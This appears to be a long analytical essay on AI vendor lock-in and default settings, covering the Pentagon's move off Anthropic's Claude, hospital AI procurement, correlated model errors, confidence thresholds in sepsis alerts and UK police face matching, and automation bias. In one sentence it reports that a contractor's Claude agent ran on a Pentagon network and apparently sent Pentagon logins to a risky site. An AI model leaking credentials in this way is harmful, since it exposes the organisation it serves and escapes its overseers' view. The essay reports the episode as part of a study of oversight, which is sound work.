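Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported a senior official's complaint that both of Anthropic's categories had wide grey areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*, 2026). The Pentagon said such restrictions put its troops at risk. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a vendor's limits make a system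 safer or more dangerous, a question few buyers settle when they choose a product.

On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's products. The military had six months to phase out Claude. The Pentagon then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a term meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or subvert a system.

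Accounts differ slightly on the date of the designation. Air Force Times puts it on 3 March. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, date the Pentagon's letter to Anthropic to 4 March. The Pentagon's public statement came on 5 March. The six months ended in late August if counted from the first announcement, or in early September if counted from the formal notice.

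### What people expected, and what happened

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude inside secure military networks, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. But any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes months.

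Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, also contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, that would need to be rebuilt. Developers stood to lose the agents they had created to sift large amounts of data. One official said staff had already gone back to Microsoft Excel for some queries that Claude used to handle.

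Some people also hoped that the order would not last. A Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement while they kept building workflows with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, expecting a settlement, and contractors debated whether to leave in a way that would let them return quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving military operations in Iran off Anthropic's products.

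The move took about seven months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Maven work had moved "months ago". *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that by mid-October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, was telling CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations. If the last systems moved on Michael's schedule, the Pentagon finished about a month after the late-August deadline.

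Both men had reason to call the move a success, since Michael was defending the department's decision and Sankar's company carried out much of it as a contractor. "No longer uses" may also be too strong. On 31 October, citing WIRED, Constantin (2026) reported in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* that a contractor's Claude agent had run on a Pentagon network for two months and appeared to have sent Pentagon logins to a risky site. Whenever those two months fell, the episode suggests a model can be running in places officials don't count when they report progress.

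Meanwhile, courts ruled both for and against Anthropic. In late August, one court ruled that the Pentagon could not ban the company's models (Deutscher, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, 2026). Four weeks later, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The government had designated the company under two laws, so the Pentagon could keep moving its systems after losing under one of them.

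### Expensive, but not irreversible

The Pentagon's dependence on Claude looks like ordinary lock-in. Staff wanted to stay, leaving was costly, and the department left only because someone outside the daily work ordered it to. Arthur's model of competing technologies does not include an authority, such as a president, who can forbid the leading technology.

A hospital probably couldn't leave its AI vendor as quickly as the Pentagon could. Rival vendors were eager for the Pentagon's business. xAI became the second company approved for classified settings the same week as the ban, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of it. The Pentagon also used Claude in a fairly shallow way. Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, running on top of existing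 software and not connected to weapons. Agents that act on their own across many systems would presumably be harder to remove.

Saunders's warning of 12 to 18 months described how long certification can take, so the seven months do not prove it wrong. Officials under a presidential deadline may have found ways to speed up certification. If they did so by examining the new models less thoroughly, the department accepted a greater safety risk to switch faster.

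Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon replaced the model inside Maven but kept the platform, which the department's AI chief says has taken over from "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. Replacing Palantir would mean finding substitutes for all of those systems' functions at once. The model may be easier to replace than the software around it, so an organization has to assess its dependence on each separately.

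Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, faced the same order but expected minimal effects because it did not depend on any single language-model vendor for any part of its work, as O'Brien and Toropin noted. Nobody has published a measurement of the result, but the company's forecast fits Michael's statement in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. By then the department was adding suppliers. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on its general AI portal on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

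### Looking for the old model's mistakes

Kahn's main worry about the switch was human error. People who had used Claude for months knew which prompts worked badly and which outputs needed a second look. After the switch, they would still be checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. Kahn told Scientific American that the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could be slightly higher early on.

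Switching to a more accurate model could let more errors through review, even if the reviewers keep all their skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers catch 90 percent of familiar kinds of error and 40 percent of unfamiliar kinds. The old model makes 10 errors per 1,000 outputs, all familiar, so on average 1 gets through. The new model makes only 6, but 4 of them are unfamiliar. On average, 0.2 of the 2 familiar errors and 2.4 of the 4 unfamiliar ones get through, a total of 2.6 per 1,000 outputs until the reviewers learn to recognize the new kinds of error.

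Officials have said nothing about the Pentagon's move that settles whether this occurred. In March an IT contractor said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. These remarks concern how people felt about the products, and an error nobody notices doesn't make a product less popular. It would be safer to run both models on the same cases for a few weeks and give reviewers a list of the errors that only the new one makes. That is difficult if the old vendor must leave by a fixed date.

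### Buyers who rarely switch

Many organizations don't make a separate choice of AI vendor. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyses a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65 percent used predictive models, and 79 percent of those used models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Many hospitals had in effect picked a likely AI supplier years earlier, when they bought a records system for other reasons. Of the hospitals with models, only 61 percent had checked them for accuracy on local patients, and 44 percent had checked them for bias.

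An old decision carries over to new equipment, as with the jackscrew's certification. But using the same vendor does not seem to make hospitals' systems equally safe. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems from 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) reports results from a test in which hospital staff enter dangerous drug orders for made-up patients and record whether the system warns them. The average hospital's system caught 54 percent of the problems in 2009 and 66 percent in 2018. Scores differed between vendors, but they also varied widely between hospitals.

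Local configuration probably explains much of that variation, since hospitals can turn many warnings on or off and make different choices. A vendor effect is also hard to isolate, because hospitals with more money and larger technical staffs may favour particular vendors and would probably configure any product more carefully. The study covers drug-ordering software, not modern AI, but it suggests that the choice of vendor does not by itself settle a hospital's safety margin. Decisions that staff make after the purchase, and can revise, appear to matter a great deal.

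The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, concluded in its 2025 decision on cloud services that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider in a year. It blamed the fees providers charge for moving data out and the technical differences between their services. A low rate of switching doesn't by itself show that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers stay too, and Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether a better option was available. For safety, though, why customers stay may matter less than their lack of experience with switching. An organization that has never moved doesn't know how long a move would take, and it may find out only when a vendor retires a model or a government bans one.

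### A second vendor may make the same mistakes

Using several vendors protects an organization against losing one of them, but much less against errors if the models tend to fail on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a four-option question, two models guessing independently among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more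 capable. Both studies predate the current models, and multiple-choice tests may be a poor guide to errors in reading head scans.

The value of a second vendor depends heavily on how much its misses overlap with the first vendor's. Suppose two products each miss 8 of every 100 bleeds and a hospital runs both, so that a bleed goes undetected only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, both products miss 0.08 × 0.08 of bleeds, or fewer than 1 in 100, and adding the second product eliminates more than nine in ten of the first one's misses. If half of the bleeds that one product misses are also missed by the other, both miss 4 in 100, and adding the second product eliminates only half of the first one's misses.

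However, shared errors make switching safer. When a new model's mistakes resemble the old one's, reviewers can apply more of their experience, which reduces Kahn's problem. The best second vendor for cross-checking is therefore the one whose mistakes staff would be least prepared for if it had to take over, because its errors differ most from the first vendor's. An organization can reduce this conflict by giving the second product some real work from the beginning, so that staff learn its errors before they depend on it.

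### Deciding before anyone knows enough

David Collingridge described the general difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma, and advised people to prefer decisions that would be cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

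The dilemma describes only part of the Pentagon's trouble. Nobody in late 2024 could have been sure that a dispute over autonomous weapons would end the relationship. But a department can see without a forecast that it has only one supplier. Buyers can also read a vendor's terms on updates, logs and permitted uses before they sign, so it seems too generous to call every later problem unforeseeable.

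*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models the timing of AI deployment using real options, a method for valuing the freedom to decide later. A firm can deploy an AI system fully today, run a limited pilot, or wait. In the next period it sees how far AI has advanced, and if it piloted or waited, it can then deploy or decline.

The payoff from running a system for one period is A·k·m, where A is the importance of the task, k is the organization's own capability with AI, and m is the quality of the available models. Quality is m₀ today and M next period, with an expected value of μ. The three choices are worth:

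- Deploy: A·k₀·m₀ − I + δ·A·(k₀ + d)·[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]
- Pilot: −p + δ × the expected value of max(A·(k₀ + ℓ)·M − I, 0)
- Wait: δ × the expected value of max(A·k₀·M − I, 0)

Full deployment costs I, which the firm can't recover, and a pilot costs p. The firm starts with capability k₀. Full deployment adds d to it and a pilot adds ℓ. Payoffs in the next period are discounted slightly, by the factor δ. The most important quantity for choosing a vendor is ρ, the share of future improvement that a system installed today can use without the firm paying for deployment again. If the firm can replace the model and keep the rest of the system, ρ is near 1. If its workflows depend on one model's behaviour, ρ is near 0.

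The "max" in the last two formulas represents the firm's freedom to decline, which makes uncertainty valuable. Tewari's illustrative values are A = 1, k₀ = 0.8, I = 2 and δ = 0.95. If M will certainly be 1.8, the later payoff is 0.8 × 1.8 − 2, which is negative, so the firm would never deploy and waiting is worth nothing. If M is equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.6, its average is still 1.8, but deploying earns 0.08 when M is 2.6. The firm deploys only in that case, and waiting is worth 0.038. Deploying today is worth the same in both situations because it commits the firm to the bad outcomes as well as the good ones.

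With the paper's other illustrative values, and today's models at a quality of 1, the choices compare as follows:

| Expected quality next period | Deploy, ρ = 0.2 | Deploy, ρ = 0.8 | Pilot | Wait | ρ needed to justify deploying now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | −0.174 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | 0.66 |
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | 0.48 |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.160 | 0.73 |

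In the middle row, a firm that could capture only a fifth of future progress should run a pilot, while one that could capture four-fifths should deploy at once. The last column falls at first because moderate progress favours a flexible system that can benefit from it. It then rises because, with faster progress, the pilot gains value more quickly than deployment does, so committing today requires even more flexibility. When models improve as fast as they do now, an organization can reasonably be keen to experiment while hesitating to commit.

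A pilot is worth more than waiting only if the firm learns something that remains useful after the model changes. Knowing how to measure errors or which cases need human judgment would remain useful, but knowing how to phrase prompts for one product mostly would not. In the middle row, the pilot could cost up to 0.223 before waiting became the better choice.

Tewari works for an investment firm that specializes in AI. The paper's numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real companies. The paper acknowledges that two periods can't represent path dependence across many generations of AI models, and that its model treats flexibility as free when it has a cost in practice. The model has two further problems for safety. It counts only the firm's own payoffs, so harm to a patient matters only if the hospital ends up paying for it. It also assumes that a firm can abandon a pilot and lose only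 what it spent, but if imprinting occurs during the pilot, the organization may be committed before it formally decides anything.

### When a pilot pays for itself

A simpler calculation is enough for many purchases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital has a 30 percent chance of choosing the wrong vendor and that switching would cost £2 million. If it commits immediately, its expected switching cost is £0.6 million (0.3 × £2 million). If it first runs a £0.2 million pilot that cuts the chance of a wrong choice to 10 percent, its expected total cost is £0.4 million (£0.2 million + 0.1 × £2 million). The pilot is the better choice unless the delay costs more than £0.2 million.

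The answer depends heavily on the switching cost. If negotiating standard data formats and full access to its logs halved the hospital's switching cost to £1 million, committing at once and running the pilot first would each have an expected cost of £0.3 million, even if the pilot's delay cost nothing. A lower switching cost can therefore replace some of the testing that a buyer would otherwise need to do first. But the £2 million covers only the move itself. The calculation should also include any harm the wrong product does before the hospital replaces it, which cheaper switching doesn't undo.

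The drop from 30 to 10 percent is probably the weakest number. In a pilot with 50 bleeds, a product that misses 8 percent of bleeds would miss 4 on average, and one that misses 4 percent would miss 2. By chance, the worse product would miss 2 or fewer nearly a quarter of the time, and the better one would miss 4 or more about one time in seven. A pilot of that size can show whether the software connects to the image archive and whether doctors can work with it, but the hospital would need several hundred bleeds to tell which product is safer. It may get those sooner by running both products on its old scans.

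## Default confidence thresholds

The vendor normally supplies a default confidence threshold. A project team that keeps it has roughly settled how many flags staff will get and how many will be false. Managers then hire enough reviewers to handle that many flags. Reviewers who find that nine flags in ten are false come to expect false ones, and after a year or two everyone regards that workload as normal.

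### What the threshold controls

Three measures describe how well a threshold works:

- Sensitivity = true cases flagged ÷ all true cases
- Specificity = other cases left unflagged ÷ all other cases
- Positive predictive value = true cases flagged ÷ all flags

Raising the confidence threshold never increases sensitivity or reduces specificity. Some true cases score lower than some false ones, so a higher threshold usually removes true positives along with false positives. Only a better model or better input can improve both measures at once.

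Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system scores 10,000 cases, of which 200 are true.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 97% |
| True cases flagged | 180 | 140 |
| False flags | 1,960 | 294 |
| Total flags | 2,140 | 434 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 32% |
| True cases found if staff can check 500 flags | about 42 | 140 |

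Staff who can check only 500 flags will find more true cases at the high threshold, even though the software misses 60 there and only 20 at the low threshold. They can check every flag at the high threshold and find all 140 true ones. At the low threshold, they will find about 500 × 180/2,140, or 42, if they pick flags at random.

Sorting the queue by score removes most of this difference. The 434 flags above the high threshold are also the highest-scoring flags at the low one, so staff who start at the top find the same 140 true cases and have time for 66 more flags. Those 66 will probably add only one or two more true cases, because the 1,706 flags between the two thresholds contain 40. A hospital with too few reviewers may therefore gain more from software that shows its scores than from a better threshold.

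Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 50 of the 10,000 cases were true, the high threshold would flag 35 of them along with about 299 others, and about 10 percent of flags would be right instead of 32 percent. A vendor's default may therefore suit a hospital where the condition is common but not one where it is rare.

A threshold also implies a judgment about which mistake is worse. If a score p really is the probability that a case is true, flagging it is worthwhile when p × (cost of a miss) exceeds (1 − p) × (cost of a false flag). The best threshold is therefore

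cost of a false flag ÷ (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss).

By this formula, the hypothetical hospital's default of 0.7 would be right only if a needless look at a scan were more than twice as bad as a missed bleed. If a miss were 50 times as bad, the threshold should be about 0.02. The default may be less unreasonable than it looks, since many products' scores are not probabilities, and a score of 0.7 might mean a 5 percent chance of a bleed. But staff can't know that until someone checks how often scans with that score actually show a bleed.

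### How often people keep the default

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. Roughly, if half of people would pick an option when they had to opt in, about three-quarters would keep it when they had to opt out. Results varied widely, and a few studies found no effect or the opposite one. Defaults had a stronger effect when people took them as a recommendation or felt they already had the option. Hospital staff seem likely to take a 0.7 threshold as a recommendation when nobody has local data and the vendor presumably had some reason for choosing it.

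Most of those studies looked at individuals making choices about things like pensions or purchases, so they are indirect evidence about a project team with technical staff. Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, provides more direct evidence. In *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018), Jacob Snow of the American Civil Liberties Union described comparing every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs at the default threshold of 80 percent. Amazon objected that 80 percent was too low for police work and recommended at least 95 percent, and soon afterwards 99. But customers got 80 percent unless they changed the setting.

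The next year, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a well-known police user of Amazon's face matching, told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. Its staff looked at the best few matches, however weak, so Amazon's recommendation had evidently not determined how the office used the tool. Amazon suspended police use of its face matching in 2020.

Language models rarely show users a confidence score. In agent products, the nearest equivalent to a confidence threshold is the setting that determines which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, examined sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, which by default asks for approval before many kinds of action. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for experienced users.

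Many of these users left the default, and more of them moved toward less checking as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably stopped approving actions in advance and started supervising the agent as it worked. A cautious default may slow the shift toward less checking without preventing it.

### A sepsis alarm on a fixed setting

Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, sold hospitals a model that scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 percent of stays but caught only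 a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

A different threshold wouldn't have fixed this model. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it scored the first higher only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Epic reported between 76 and 83 percent on the same measure. A hospital that trusted Epic's figures would have expected a much better tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms than the model could achieve at any threshold.

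The same threshold can also produce more alarms when the patients change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 cases. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients, but daily alerts rose by 43 percent, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9 to 21 percent. At least some of the extra alerts may have been reasonable, since COVID-19 patients were very ill. But they still added work for the nurses who answered them, just as a lower threshold would have.

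In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis onset, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore apply to the old version.

### The threshold that police raised for a month

British police provide a better-documented case of the effects of changing the setting. Forces use the Police National Database to compare photographs of unknown people, often from CCTV, with pictures of people police have previously detained. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the face-matching software. The software, from the German company Cognitec, lists the faces that score above a threshold. A trained operator and then an investigator must look at each possible match, and police are supposed to treat it as a lead, not as evidence.

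The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the tests in winter 2023, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police images, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people. The collection included the volunteer's picture in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any face returned was a false match.

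| Threshold | True matches found | False matches: everyone | White | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

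The true-match column is sensitivity, and the false-match rate is one minus specificity. At a threshold of 0.80, women also had more false matches than men (3.8 against 1.5 percent), and people under 42 had more than older people. A false match harms whoever in the database resembles the person in the crime photograph, usually someone of the same ethnicity and gender.

Press coverage has focused on the finding that, at a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. At 0.70, the ratio was only about five, but the software returned a wrong face in nearly three-quarters of the searches for Black women. Judging fairness by the ratio alone would therefore favor the worse setting. A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false matches for every group but found only 87 percent of the true matches for Black volunteers, compared with 98 percent for Asian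 volunteers.

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey used internal police documents to reconstruct what followed. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy among forces, ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month.

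### Were the lost leads any good?

The forces' complaint has some weight, because a search that returns nothing can't help solve a burglary, and a threshold that excludes the right person leaves a victim worse off. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He also pointed out that police waste their own time on wrong matches.

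How much the forces lost depends on how many of the missing matches were correct, and the complaints that Wilding and Boffey quote don't include that figure. If the higher setting was around 0.85, where the laboratory could no longer detect significant differences in false matches between groups, the test suggests that police would have lost only about two true matches in every hundred. In that case, nearly all the searches that now came back empty would previously have returned only the wrong people.

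But the volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed the whole face. Faces from CCTV are often blurred or at an angle, so a true match may score much lower. The laboratory warned that police might have to adjust the threshold to suit the image quality. The higher setting could therefore have hidden many more correct matches in real cases than in the test.

One Scottish figure suggests that most possible matches produced no useful lead. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24 and obtained 57 positive matches or leads, or 1.5 percent. If the software returned candidates in 56 percent of those searches, fewer than 3 percent of the searches with candidates produced a positive match or lead. Scottish cases may differ from English ones, and police may not have recorded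 every useful result. Still, 14 percent is about nine times 1.5 percent, so the higher threshold could in principle have kept all of those leads. Only a check of which candidates it removed would show whether it did.

The forces could see the drop in possible matches within weeks, but they had no comparable count of the people the software had wrongly suggested, or of how many of those people officers had questioned. Dekker blames the same imbalance for drift. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said this was "more by luck than design".

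In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away after facial recognition software suggested him as a match. In Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Choudhury said the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no beard. *The rise of facial recognition policing*, also from Liberty Investigates, quotes a letter in which Thames Valley Police accepted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves. Nobody has shown that the higher threshold would have prevented this arrest, since that depends on the match's score.

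The episode looks more like self-reinforcement than sensitive dependence. Forces had got used to a tool that returned a face in more than half of searches, so a setting that returned one in a seventh of them looked broken. The direction of each change was predictable, and nothing in the record suggests that a slightly different setting in 2021, when the police last upgraded the software, would have led to a very different result. Neither the laboratory nor the Home Office explains who chose the original value, so it isn't clear that it was the vendor's default.

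### The setting and the replacement in 2026

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. According to the Home Office's summary, the operational setting finds over 99 percent of true matches. The laboratory's table gives 99.0 percent at a threshold of 0.80 and 97.4 percent at 0.85, so the setting is probably about 0.80 or lower.

At that setting, false matches on the real database could be more or less common than in the table. Police search about a hundred times as many images, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. But most people police arrest are white men, the group with the fewest false matches in the test.

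The police could also have upgraded the software instead of moving the threshold, which might have reduced false matches without losing as many true ones. Cognitec released the version in the database, 5.5, in 2020, and the current version was 5.9 by the time the laboratory published its results, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

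The government instead bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. In the laboratory's tests, it found every true match and returned no false ones, for any group, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The choice of threshold within that range therefore hardly matters for clear photographs. Blurred ones may still require a trade-off between missing true matches and returning false ones, and the old threshold can't be used to set the new one because the two products score on different scales. The Home Office promises in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia tests that officials will monitor the new service's fairness in use, and leaves it to the police to change the national settings if necessary.

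The replacement has been slow. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests early the next year. In March 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones, was still promising Parliament that they would happen "in the coming months" (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2026). She also said that the government had committed £26 million to the new system and that one chief constable sets the current threshold for every force.

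In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, adds that some investigators did not know they had to make further enquiries before acting on a match. The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, with at least one possible match in 74 percent of them, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells such software. That percentage is higher than the police chiefs' figure from before the threshold was raised and then lowered, but the inspectors may have counted differently, so the two percentages can't show that police lowered the setting further.

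### Why a quick change may not last

A confidence threshold can become locked in because people build arrangements around it, even though an administrator can change the setting in seconds.

If the hospital in the worked example moves from the high threshold to the low one, its reviewers face 2,140 flags instead of 434. At five minutes each, the extra 1,706 flags take 142 hours to review and contain 40 true cases, so finding each additional case takes about three and a half hours. The hospital may well think catching a missed bleed is worth that time. But unless it finds the hours first, reviewers will rush and the hospital won't get the extra sensitivity in practice.

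Moving to a stricter setting frees time but creates different work. Staff need another way to look for the cases the software no longer shows them, and managers have to stop treating fewer flags as worse performance. Analysts also need to record the date of the change in the audit scripts, or next year's analyst will mistake its effect for a change in the patients.

The police had too little time to do much of this before they changed the threshold. Better photographs would have helped, for example. The inspectors found users searching with blurred images and images that contained several faces. Clearer pictures would raise the scores of true matches, so a higher threshold would exclude fewer of them. For some crimes, no better picture exists, but an operator can at least crop out the other faces.

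Documents that mention the number can also mislead. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* lists the thresholds that police forces use for live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people as they pass. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use 0.64, and Essex Police has used 55. These settings don't show which force was stricter, because Essex's software came from a different company and the laboratory warns against comparing thresholds across algorithms. For the same reason, an organization that changes vendors can't assume that its old threshold will be equally strict in the new software.

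### What regular re-testing can do

Re-testing on a fixed schedule means somebody has to look at the threshold even when nothing has gone wrong. A hospital should also re-test after every vendor update. Reviewers learn quickly which flags were false, but the most important errors are true cases that fell below the threshold, and reviewers don't learn about those unless someone examines cases the software did not flag.

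In the worked example, the high threshold leaves 9,566 cases unflagged, and 60 of them are misses, meaning true cases that should have been flagged. Checking 500 of the unflagged cases at random would take about 42 hours and find about 3 misses. Checking cases that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. The 1,706 cases between the two thresholds contain 40 of the 60 misses, so 500 checks there would find about 12. From those 12, the hospital would estimate 40 misses in that range, though chance could put the estimate anywhere from about 20 to 65. The other 20 misses have very low scores, and the hospital would have to find them through later diagnoses or a smaller random sample.

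The 42 hours of labour therefore produce only a rough estimate, but once doctors have established the right answer for a set of scans, the hospital can reuse the set to compare several thresholds or test a new version of the software. It still has to add recent cases, because an old set will not show whether the patients have changed.

Re-testing does not ensure that anyone acts on the result. The British tests found the bias, and the police chiefs responded within weeks but reversed their response almost as quickly. The public learned of the problem more than a year later. According to the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), even the ICO, the data protection regulator, had heard only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

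An organization can make reversal harder by agreeing beforehand what evidence would justify it. South Wales Police allows officers to lower the threshold for live facial recognition only if their application gives "a full rationale". In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) set out government plans for an independent body that could enforce standards on all police use of facial recognition. If a rule like the one in South Wales had applied to the national database in 2024, the forces might have had to sample the matches they had lost and show how many identified the right person.

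## Which staff review AI outputs

The hypothetical hospital's decision to have its most junior doctor check the software's flags at night affects who keeps reading scans without help, which software errors anyone writes down, and which posts the next budget will pay for.

When a hospital assigns a junior doctor to review AI results on night scans, senior radiologists stop reading those scans, and the junior doctor learns to read them with the software's result already on the screen. If the junior doctor checks only the scans the software flags, the hospital will have a record of false alarms but not of missed bleeds. A year later, someone in finance may ask why the hospital needs a radiologist on call for work that a junior doctor seems to handle, and the hospital won't have the figures on missed bleeds it needs to answer.

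### Agreeing with a wrong answer

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias takes two forms: acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system fails to flag. Most of the recent trials test the first, often by giving professionals advice that the researchers know is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases where they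 appeared. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop was probably larger among those who read a wrong suggestion.

All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using and checking AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial had no untrained group. The training may therefore have reduced the problem, though it did not remove it.

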